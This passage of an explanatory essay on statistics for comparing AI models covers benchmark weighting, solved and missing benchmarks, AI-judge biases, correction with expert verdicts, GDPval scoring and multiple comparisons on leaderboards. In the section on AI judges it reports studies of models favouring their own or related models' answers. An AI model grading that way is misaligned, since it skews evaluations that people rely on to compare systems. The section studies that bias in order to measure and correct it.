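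*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for agent benchmarks. One part of the error in a model's standing shrinks only with more benchmarks, another shrinks with the total number of tasks, and a third depends on the number of *scaffolds*, the software through which a model uses tools. It is therefore better to spread a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks, provided the extra benchmarks are about as informative and cost nothing to set up.

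They estimated these parts from about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of 0.71, while running everything costs more than $47,000. These figures are for ranking many models, some with scores far apart, and may not apply when comparing two models with similar scores.

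Researchers report some intervals for a fixed set of tasks or benchmarks and others that allow for a different choice, often without saying which. Agarwal and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed and resample only the runs within each task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) resamples evaluation tasks 10,000 times, keeping the two models' results on each task together, and notes that the interval holds for a fixed evaluation setup. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording prompts affects models, resamples its six benchmarks. That allows for a different choice of benchmarks, but with only six the bootstrap interval is too narrow, typically about 30% narrower than one from the t distribution. With the three benchmarks in the example, it would be 0.48 to 0.60 instead of 0.38 to 0.69, because no resample can average outside the range of the observed results.

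A comparison can also make a narrower claim, limited to the same items. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports one interval for results on a different set of tasks and another for a rerun of the same tasks, and explains that the two measure different things. The second interval reflects only prediction noise.

Which interval to report depends on the claim. For "A does better than B on average over these three benchmarks", the right interval is 0.503 to 0.564, or the wider version if the benchmarks share sources. For "A does better than B on benchmarks of this kind", it is 0.38 to 0.69. This second interval assumes that benchmarks are drawn at random, which they are not, and new ones tend to be harder than old ones. With only a handful of benchmarks, it is probably best to make the narrower claim explicitly and show the separate results. How to do better is still partly an open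 question. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) works out the uncertainty in models' ranks on a single benchmark and leaves combining several to future work.

### Choosing the weights

The weights define what the combined figure measures, and changing them can change the result. Suppose the three benchmarks in the example have 2,000, 200 and 800 items, and the first two test coding while the third tests reading.

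| Weighting | Weights | Global win probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every benchmark equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.503 to 0.564 |
| Every item equal | 0.67, 0.07, 0.27 | 0.515 | 0.492 to 0.537 |
| Every category equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.520 | 0.491 to 0.549 |

Only the first interval excludes 0.5.

Weighting benchmarks by item count usually gives a narrower interval, but the weights then depend on how many items each benchmark happens to have. If every item counted equally in an average of MMLU-Pro and AIME25, AIME25's 30 problems would have a weight of 0.25%. MMLU-Pro would have about 400 times as much, which doesn't reflect the relative importance of hard mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Item counts make sense as weights only when they reflect how often users face each kind of task.

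Equal weights for benchmarks avoid this problem, but someone has to decide what counts as one benchmark. Splitting a coding benchmark into three parts would triple the weight of coding. The developers of the Beam model first average the benchmarks within each category, such as safety or following instructions, and then average the categories. This keeps a category with many benchmarks from dominating, but someone still has to choose the categories. HELM groups 40 data sets into its 16 scenarios, and Perlitz and colleagues found that data sets in the same scenario ranked models no more similarly than data sets in different scenarios. When each data set was counted separately, the chance that a new selection would swap the top two models fell from 22% to 14%.

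A benchmark's name can also be a poor guide to the subjects that its weight brings into the combined figure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that more than half of the English MMLU questions are about the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of those in its Korean counterpart are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A tester who averages the two as a measure of general knowledge in two languages is also combining two different mixes of subjects.

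The best weights match the intended use. In one scenario in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, selecting English legal questions that required reasoning and a written answer changed which of 15 models came first. Most testers don't know their users' tasks that well, so equal weights are a reasonable default for them. In either case, testers should fix the weights before seeing the results and show the results under at least one alternative set, so that readers know if the conclusion changes as easily as it does in the table.

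### Benchmarks that are nearly solved

When both models get almost everything right, nearly every item is a tie, so the win probability is close to 0.5. If A gets 99% right and B 97%, B makes three times as many mistakes, but A's win probability is only 0.51. In an extreme case, all four algorithms had a perfect score on one of Demšar's 14 data sets, on telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, so it could not distinguish them.

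Adding a fully solved benchmark to the three in the example moves the global win probability a quarter of the way to 0.5, from 0.533 to 0.525. The standard error also shrinks by a quarter, from 0.0157 to 0.0118, because the new benchmark adds almost no uncertainty. The interval, now 0.502 to 0.548, therefore still excludes 0.5. Adding seven solved benchmarks instead of one would give 0.510, with an interval of 0.501 to 0.519. If the benchmarks are fixed and equally weighted, solved ones make a difference look smaller without making it less certain. They also make global win probabilities from different years hard to compare, because models tie more often on the same benchmarks as they improve.

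Whether to include benchmarks that both models have solved depends on the claim being made. If users spend most of their time on tasks that both models can handle, a figure near 0.5 is correct, and the choice of model matters little to them. If the purpose is to find out which model is more capable, solved benchmarks only pull the figure toward 0.5. A tester can exclude them with a rule set in advance, such as leaving out every benchmark on which earlier models scored above 95%. A tester who decides after seeing A's and B's results could easily drop inconvenient benchmarks.

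Solved benchmarks are also a reason not to use *precision weights*, which are common when medical researchers combine several trials. These weights are proportional to 1/SE², which minimizes the standard error of the combined figure if the benchmarks' errors are unrelated. But ties make a benchmark's standard error small, so a nearly solved benchmark gets a very large weight. Suppose a fourth benchmark has a win probability of 0.502 with a standard error of 0.003. It would receive 94% of the total weight, and the global win probability would be 0.503. The benchmarks that can still tell the models apart would barely affect the result.

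### Missing benchmarks

Published results rarely cover the same benchmarks. Sassella and colleagues listed the benchmarks used in the papers that introduced Llama 3, Qwen3, gpt-oss and DeepSeekMoE. The four papers used 49 benchmarks in total, and their lists differed greatly. Independent testing also has gaps. Only nine of the 54 models that Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed had results on all nine benchmarks.

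A comparison of two models needs item-level results from both, so it can use only the benchmarks they have in common. The example shows how much a gap can matter:

| Missing benchmark | Global win probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.503 to 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.496 to 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.476 to 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.518 to 0.602 |

The models look exactly equal without benchmark 2, and A's lead nearly doubles without benchmark 3. The table is also useful when no results are missing, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on a single benchmark.

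Missing results are especially harmful when a developer publishes only favourable ones, because the omitted benchmarks would have lowered the combined figure and no interval corrects for that. It is better to work out how bad a missing result would have to be to change the conclusion than to enter 0.5 for it, which treats the absence of evidence as evidence of a tie. If benchmark 3 were missing, for example, A's win probability on it would have to be below 0.38 to bring the global figure below 0.5. Readers can then judge whether a result that low is plausible.

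Missing benchmark results also affect comparisons across pairs of models. If A and B share ten benchmarks but A and C share only four, A's two global win probabilities are averages over different tests, and A may have the higher one against the stronger model. A ranking should compare all pairs on the same benchmarks, even if that means dropping some.

Individual items can be missing too. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, one model has results for 99 of the 100 tasks, and leaving out the hundredth hardly matters. But the reason an item is missing may affect how it should be scored. When Sassella and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano through Microsoft's Azure service, Azure's safety filter blocked some questions, and their program skipped them. A customer of that service would get no answer to a blocked question, so counting it as a loss would be more realistic than leaving it out.

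### Results that cancel out

If A's win probability is 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.30 on another, the global figure is 0.50, the same as for two models that are equal on both. Demšar objected to average accuracies partly because an excellent result on one data set can make up for poor results elsewhere. This can also happen with the global win probability, but each benchmark's effect is limited. With ten equally weighted benchmarks, each can move the figure by at most 0.05 from where a tie on that benchmark would put it.

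Such reversals are common. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, which tested 15 open models, 29.5% of model pairs ranked in opposite order on science questions and on art and sports questions. Models with nearly the same overall accuracy often had different strengths. Among pairs within five percentage points of each other in overall accuracy, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a typical subject.

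Davies Smith and colleagues suggest reading the global figure as a trade-off when a treatment helps on some endpoints and harms on others. This reading suits benchmarks if the weights reflect how many wins on one benchmark would make up for a loss on another. Default weights do not reflect this, and the separate results are more useful to someone who can use one model for coding and the other for reading.

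Cochran's Q is a standard test of whether the benchmarks differ by more than their errors explain. It divides each benchmark's squared distance from the precision-weighted average by that benchmark's squared standard error and adds up the results, which gives 7.7 for the three benchmarks. If all three had the same true win probability and unrelated errors, a value at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time. A's advantage therefore probably varies between the benchmarks, and benchmark 2 is the only one whose interval excludes 0.5. "A is better on benchmark 2, with no clear difference on the other two" is a more accurate summary than "A is better, with a win probability of 0.533".

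## What changes when a judge decides who won?

So far, every answer has had its own score. An essay, a slide deck or a legal memo may not have one, so testers show two answers to a judge, either a person or another AI model, and ask which is better. The result is a verdict on the pair.

Without scores, the rank formula in the trial method has nothing to sort. Comparing answers to different items no longer makes sense either, because nobody can say whether A's memo on a lease is better than B's essay on whales. Models can still be compared on the same item. The verdict gives each item a win fraction of 1, 0.5 or 0, and the clustered standard error and the average over benchmarks work as before. With many models, verdicts also take more work than scores. Twenty models need 20 scores per item, but 190 verdicts if every pair is judged.

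A verdict need not follow from any ordering of the answers. Suppose a judge compares three answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and picks whichever of two answers is better on most criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Z | X | Y |
| Tone | Y | Z | X |

A judge may prefer answer X to Y for its accuracy and clarity, Y to Z for its accuracy and tone, and Z to X for its clarity and tone. Each verdict is reasonable, but no ranking of the three answers agrees with all three verdicts.

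### Preference for a position

AI judges often pick an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured this on summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, and four AI judges compared every pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

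Other recent measurements are similar. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight AI judges compare chatbot answers containing advertising. Their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the best judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Nearly all of these judges are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so the best current models may do better.

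Earlier studies mostly found that judges favour the first answer, but the direction varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the answers. Claude chose the answer shown second both times on 794 of them, and the answer shown first both times on only one. In the Guardian data, the direction depended mainly on the layout. When the article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary shown first both times on 52% of pairs and the one shown second both times on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

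The order in which a judge sees two summaries can greatly change a win probability. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 75.6% of all its verdicts. A tester who always showed model A's summary first would get a win probability of about 0.76 for model A even if the two models were equally good.

### Preference for longer answers

In the same experiment, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of comparisons.

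Suppose two models are equally good, but A's summary is longer on 70% of items. If the judge picks the longer summary 74% of the time, purely out of bias, A's win probability would be 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.60. If the judge picks the longer summary 57% of the time, it would be about 0.53.

Some of that preference may be justified, because a longer summary can contain more of what matters. Fixing the length also changes what the test measures. If a model normally gives users long answers, a test of shortened answers compares text that those users don't receive. Testers who control the length should probably report results both with and without that control.

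### Preference for the judge's own style

An AI judge may also favour answers written by itself or a related model. Recent evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS-120b was both a writer and a judge of the Guardian summaries, and Zarei and colleagues found that overall it did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges did.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, reports a less reassuring result. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with human experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other models. The paper cites earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. But agreement was also lower for more capable models in general, since their work is harder to tell from an expert's, and low agreement doesn't show which side the grader favoured.

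A preference of this kind matters more than a preference for a position because it affects the same model wherever its answer appears, so swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove it.

### Cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. For four sets of three models, they had an AI judge compare the answers to each instruction in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they did so on 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance in this respect.

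Many cycles seem to come from position bias. Zarei and colleagues counted only sets of three summaries for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. But this filter excludes most of the difficult cases, and it left as few as 117 of 800 sets in one combination. Changing the judge's instructions does not seem to fix the problem easily, since *ELSPR* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt with six different prompts had limited success.

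Cycles on single items rarely produce a cycle between models. Overall cycles can also arise from ordinary scores, without a judge. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 models when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, but the ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent. It is safest to have the judge compare A with B directly. If A wins 60% against some third model and B wins 55%, that doesn't show that A would beat B.

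### Why more items do not help

Suppose A and B are equally good and there are no ties, so A's true win probability is 0.50. The judge identifies all of A's wins correctly but wrongly credits A with 10% of B's wins. As the number of items grows, the estimate of A's win probability approaches 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.55.

| Unrelated items | Typical estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.452 to 0.648 |
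| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.519 to 0.581 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.540 to 0.560 |

The interval still contains the true value with 100 items but not with 1,000, because adding items narrows the interval without correcting the error in the estimate. With 1,000 items, the tester will therefore wrongly conclude that A is better.

Clustering standard errors by passage does not reveal the judge's average bias. The calculation starts by subtracting the overall win probability from each win fraction, so a bias that raises every win fraction by the same amount cancels out. If the judge is more biased on some passages than on others, the clustered standard error includes that variation, but the average bias remains in the estimated win probability.

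Adding benchmarks does not reduce the error from a biased judge if the same judge decides them all. If the win probability is 0.05 too high on each of ten benchmarks, their average, the global win probability, is also 0.05 too high, while the combined interval gets narrower. If the judge decides only one of the ten and the others have answer keys, the global win probability is off by just 0.005.

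Two error rates describe such a judge. Let s be the share of A's true wins that the judge gives to A, and α the share of B's true wins that it wrongly gives to A. If θ is the true win probability and there are no ties, the estimate tends to

q = sθ + α(1 − θ).

In the example, s is 1 and α is 0.10. If the judge is instead wrong equally often in both directions, with s = 0.90 and α = 0.10, two equal models get the correct 0.50, and a true value of 0.60 becomes 0.58. Errors that favour neither model therefore pull the figure toward 0.5 but leave the same model ahead, as long as the judge is right more often than not. Errors that favour one model are more dangerous because they can change which model comes out ahead.

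### Asking in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a verdict if the judge picks the same answer both times and records a tie otherwise. This is the same as averaging the two verdicts. The two verdicts should still give the item only one win fraction.

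Asking the judge in both orders removes the advantage of the favoured position but creates many artificial ties. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's two verdicts conflicted on 53% of pairs. Suppose that model A deserves to win 60% of the time, both on these pairs and on the rest, and that the judge is right whenever its two verdicts agree. If a tie counts as half a win, A's estimated win probability is then 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.60, or about 0.55.

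A judge's contradictory verdicts on a pair of answers may not mean that the answers are equally good. Zarei and colleagues checked whether pairs of summaries that received contradictory verdicts were more alike than other pairs, and found a negligible difference. Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar quality, so this result does not settle the question.

Asking the judge once per item, with the two answers in random order, takes half as many calls as asking in both orders. The expected result is the same, but the standard error is larger because an item where the verdict depends on the order counts as a random win or loss instead of half a win.

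Testers can also let the judge answer "equal". On the same summaries, the share of "equal" verdicts ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the judge and the layout. The number of ties therefore depends partly on the judge. If one judge never declares a tie and gives A a win probability of 0.60, another judge that agrees with it but calls a random 26% of the pairs equal will give A 0.574. Testers should publish the share of ties and the judge's instructions about them.

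However, offering the option made the judges' verdicts less consistent overall in six of the eight combinations, because judges now called many pairs equal in one order but picked a winner in the other. Averaging gives such a pair 0.75 or 0.25, while a rule that turns all disagreements into ties gives it 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet when the article came first, offering it raised the share of the model's verdicts for the first summary from 76% to 85%.

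The option worked better when the judge assessed each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries first. Together, these changes reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. These verdicts are more trustworthy, but so many ties move a win probability much closer to 0.5 and leave fewer items that distinguish the models.

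Order swaps work because the tester can change the order without changing the answers, but length and style are part of the answers. If model A writes longer answers and wins 60% of verdicts, the verdicts look the same whether A is better or the judge likes long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about statistical models meant to remove such biases using verdicts alone. Except for position, the size of the correction comes from the assumptions built into these models.

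### Using several judges

Judges often disagree with each other. Zarei and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got values from 0.29 to 0.52. The judges still ranked the four models in broadly similar orders.

If the result is meant to hold for more than one particular judge, the choice of judge is a second source of variation, after the choice of items. Suppose four judges decide the same items and give model A win probabilities of 0.55, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.54. These have an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.037, so the standard error from the choice of judges is 0.037/√4, or 0.019. If the standard error from the items is 0.015, the combined error is √(0.019² + 0.015²), or about 0.024.

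The interval is then 0.485 to 0.595, using a multiplier of 2.30 because there are only four judges. Counting only the error from the items would give 0.511 to 0.569, and A would appear better. Adding judges can reduce the error from the judges, but adding items cannot.

Four versions of one company's model are unlikely to be independent judges, and the spread between judges shows only the biases on which they differ. All four judges of the Guardian summaries tended to choose the longer one, even after the rewriting, when each chose it between 55% and 59% of the time. If every judge shares an error, a panel will agree on the wrong answer, and the interval will be too narrow, just as it would be with a single judge.

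### Correcting with human verdicts

To measure a bias that all AI judges share, one needs better verdicts on at least some of the items. Human experts can judge a random sample, and comparing their verdicts with the AI judge's gives estimates of s and α. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses these rates to correct the share of answers that an AI judge accepts as right. The same formula corrects a win probability without ties:

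θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

In the example where the judge gives 10% of B's wins to A, the corrected win probability is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50, which is the true value.

The correction makes the interval wider for two reasons. It divides by s − α, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, and the error rates are themselves estimates. If the AI judge decides M unrelated items, and the human sample has n₁ wins for A and n₀ wins for B, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

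[ q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀ ] / (s − α)².

Only the first term shrinks when the AI judge decides more items, because the other two depend on the size of the human sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends intervals that include both sources of uncertainty, and notes that many published evaluations give no interval.

A judge can agree with the experts on most items and still not be useful. If A truly wins 90% of items, a judge that always picks A agrees with the experts 90% of the time. But s and α are then both 1, so the formula would divide by zero.

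The next table compares the options for two equally good models. Each AI judge decides 1,000 items, plus another 200 that experts also judged, of which each model won 100. The first judge has s = 0.80 and α = 0.30, and the second has s = 0.95 and α = 0.10.

| Method | 95% interval, weaker judge | 95% interval, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts without correction | 0.519 to 0.581 | 0.494 to 0.556 |
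| AI verdicts corrected with the formula | 0.366 to 0.634 | 0.444 to 0.556 |
| The 200 human verdicts alone | 0.431 to 0.569 | 0.431 to 0.569 |
| Human and AI verdicts combined (PPI++) | 0.438 to 0.562 | 0.456 to 0.544 |

With the weaker judge, the corrected interval is more than four times as wide as the uncorrected one. It is also wider than the interval from the human verdicts alone, so the tester would have done better to ignore the AI judge. The formula uses the human verdicts only to estimate error rates, although they are also direct evidence about which model is better.

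PPI++, a form of *prediction-powered inference*, makes better use of them. It starts from the average human verdict. It then subtracts the AI judge's average on the items with human verdicts from its average on the items without them, and adds part of the difference. If the AI judge favours A less on the human-judged items than on the rest, that sample was probably unlucky for A, and the method raises the estimate a little. Because it uses only averages, it can also count a tie as half a win, which the formula with s and α cannot.

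*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tried these methods on three pairs of models with human verdicts on all items, using a random 10% of those verdicts for calibration. The uncorrected win rates were consistently off, and the formula gave intervals too wide to be useful. Over 1,000 random choices of the calibration sample, the intervals from PPI++ and two related methods covered the true value about as often as they should, but they were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Around 0.5, such an interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, which is too wide to separate most models worth comparing.

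The human sample must also cover the models being compared. The paper found that judges' error rates varied substantially between settings, and a judge that favours its own style will have different error rates for different pairs of models. Using error rates measured on last year's models may therefore make this year's comparison worse. The sample should also come from many clusters, since twenty questions about one passage mostly show how the judge handles that passage. *DIAL* (2026) combines several of these remedies. It estimates the effect of order separately from how well the judges match human preferences, using a limited number of human comparisons, and carries the uncertainty from both steps into the final result.

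### Expert judges: the case of GDPval

GDPval is probably the best-known benchmark with expert judges. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or building a financial spreadsheet. The public part has 220 tasks, five per occupation. People who work in the occupation read the task and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. For their main results, each model did each of the 220 public tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

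Experts may have recognised some of the models even though the names were hidden, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Human judges can therefore favour certain models too.

GDPval's main figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties, so a tie counts as a full win. Win probability counts a tie as half a win. If a model wins 30%, ties 20% and loses 50%, GDPval reports 50%, while the win probability is 0.40. The model in this example loses much more often than it wins, even though a score of 50% looks like parity with the professionals. Scored the same way, the professionals would get 70%, so the result also depends on which side is scored.

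The latest full set of these figures appears to be from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is clear progress from the 2025 paper, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had 47.6%. But these figures combine wins and ties. If a tie counts as half a win, 84.9% could mean a win probability anywhere from 0.42, if every success was a tie, to 0.85, if none was. If 20% of all comparisons were ties, it would be 0.75.

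Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other a win or a loss. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they judged it better than the professional's in 23% of their ratings.

How disagreement between experts affects the win probability depends on whether each task has one correct verdict. If it does and experts sometimes miss it, their errors pull the result toward 0.5. With no ties and independent errors, 71% agreement would mean that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time, which turns a true win probability of 0.60 into a measured 0.565. If experts simply want different things, their disagreement belongs in the win probability, which is then the chance that a randomly chosen expert prefers the model's work. Averaging over several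 experts estimates that chance without bias. This second interpretation seems more sensible for most office work.

Clustering by occupation accounts for two reasons that results may be correlated: tasks from one occupation resemble each other, and the same small group of experts may grade several of them. A strict group of accountants, for example, could lower a model's results on all five accounting tasks. Clustering can account for shared judges here because different occupations have different judges, but it would not reveal a bias common to all the experts.

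Suppose we average the nine comparisons for each task, and the resulting win fractions have a standard deviation of 0.35 and an intracluster correlation of 0.1. With five tasks per occupation, the design effect is 1.4, and the interval extends about 0.056 on either side of the estimate. Treating all 1,980 comparisons as independent would give only 0.022. Patwardhan and colleagues compute their intervals for agreement between graders by resampling the grades of each piece of work but not the tasks, so those intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing these 220 tasks.

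**From professionals to rival models.** GDPval compares every model with a professional, which does not give the win probability of one model against another. When two models both beat the professional on a task, no judge has decided which of them did better. This happens more often as models improve, and it affects most tasks when one model beats the professional 85% of the time and the other 80%. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested replacing the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models.

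Published results have since moved toward comparisons between models. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings instead of a "wins or ties" figure. The ratings come from GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from OpenAI's tasks. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748, which gives Claude Fable 5 a win probability of about 0.52 on the usual Elo scale. In September, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

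Grading GDPval with an AI judge is much cheaper than using experts, but the judge may be checked against only a few expert verdicts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and also counted ties as full successes. The judge's verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 56% to 87%, so the judge might be nearly as good as a second expert or only slightly better than chance.

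OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines whether customers' use of the company's strongest models grew most in the business departments whose work GPT-5.6 improved on most in GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Treating the departments as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link or with none.

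## What changes when the same models are paired many times?

A trial compares two arms once, whereas a leaderboard of M models has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Each model's answers are used in M − 1 of those pairs. The win probability and clustered standard error for any single pair are still calculated as before. Problems arise when pairs are combined, for example to find the best model.

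### One answer in many comparisons

If model A writes a bad answer to an item, it may lose to models B, C and D on that item. Those three losses all come from the same bad answer, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose ten equally good models answer each item, and their scores are unrelated and never tie. A beats B with probability 1/2. It beats both B and C if its score is the highest of the three, which has probability 1/3. The covariance between the two results is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each result has variance 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. For right-or-wrong scores, the correlation is 1/2, because each result depends on the difference between A's score and the other model's. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) makes the same point about several models' leads over one rival.

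A's average win fraction against its nine rivals on 100 items comes from 900 matches. With a correlation of 1/3, the design effect is 1 + 8/3 = 3.67, so these matches give only as much information as about 245 independent ones. The standard error of A's average is 0.032, while treating the matches as independent would give 0.017.

Pairs with no model in common can be related too. If A and C can search the web and B and D cannot, an item about recent news will favour A over B and also C over D.

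The bootstrap therefore resamples items, or clusters of items if they share a source. The cluster bootstrap described earlier works if the tester keeps all M answers to each item together and recalculates every win probability in each resample. Matches that share an answer or an item then stay together. This changes nothing for a single pair, which has only one match per item, but it gives the right error for anything that combines pairs, such as an average win fraction or a rank.

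Some recent papers resample whole groups of related results. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) resamples whole source problems, each of which can produce six related results because it has two versions and up to three models attempt each. *Video2World* (2026), a coding benchmark, ranks ten candidates from 243 human judgments and resamples the videos that the tasks come from. It does not resample the raters, so its intervals hold only for that group of raters.

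When benchmark scores are the only data, the benchmark is the unit of analysis. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) ranks 288 models for banking work by comparing each model's published score on a benchmark with every other model's. If a benchmark has scores for 100 models, those 100 scores produce 4,950 comparisons.

A general claim about models, such as that new versions usually beat old ones, treats the models as a sample, as well as the items. Two pairs that share a model are then related, however many items there are. Statisticians call such data *dyadic*, and standard errors for them include a covariance for every two pairs with a common model. Another option is to resample whole families of models. Neither method is necessary for a claim about two named models.

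### Many pairs, many false differences

A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equal models 5% of the time. Four equal models make six pairs, and if the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equal models answering 400 shared questions and found at least one false difference in 19.2% of them. The rate is below 26.5% because the pairs share models, which makes the tests positively correlated. False differences then tend to occur in the same simulations, so fewer simulations have any.

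The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. In the simulation it brought the rate down to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes also compared the six small models from the earlier MMLU-Pro results, whose accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs looked different without a correction, and three still did under both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. One of those three was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Even three may be too many, since these tests ignore the clustering by subject.

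Bonferroni ignores the correlation between pairs, but this costs little. If all models' scores vary equally and are equally correlated, Tukey's method gives exact multipliers for large samples:

| Models | Pairs | Uncorrected | Tukey | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.96 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 3.26 |

When items are clustered, one can find the multiplier for the standard errors by resampling. For each resample, one calculates how many standard errors each pair's win probability has moved from its original value and records the largest movement. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these largest movements. Chandrahas's Python package tests all pairs with either Holm's correction or the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false differences among those reported. Kotawala leaves to future work how many items a benchmark needs when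 the pairs overlap.

On a long leaderboard, most gaps between adjacent models are too small for the correction to matter. Yang and Chen checked the 394 gaps between adjacent models on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results on 28,659 items. Even without correction, only three gaps were large enough to count as evidence of a difference. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors.

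### Wins that go round in a circle

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Item | A | B | C | Order on this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |

A beats B on items 1 and 3, B beats C on items 1 and 2, and C beats A on items 2 and 3. Each win probability is 0.67, but no ranking of the models agrees with all three comparisons. The mean scores don't rank the models either, because each model's mean is 2.

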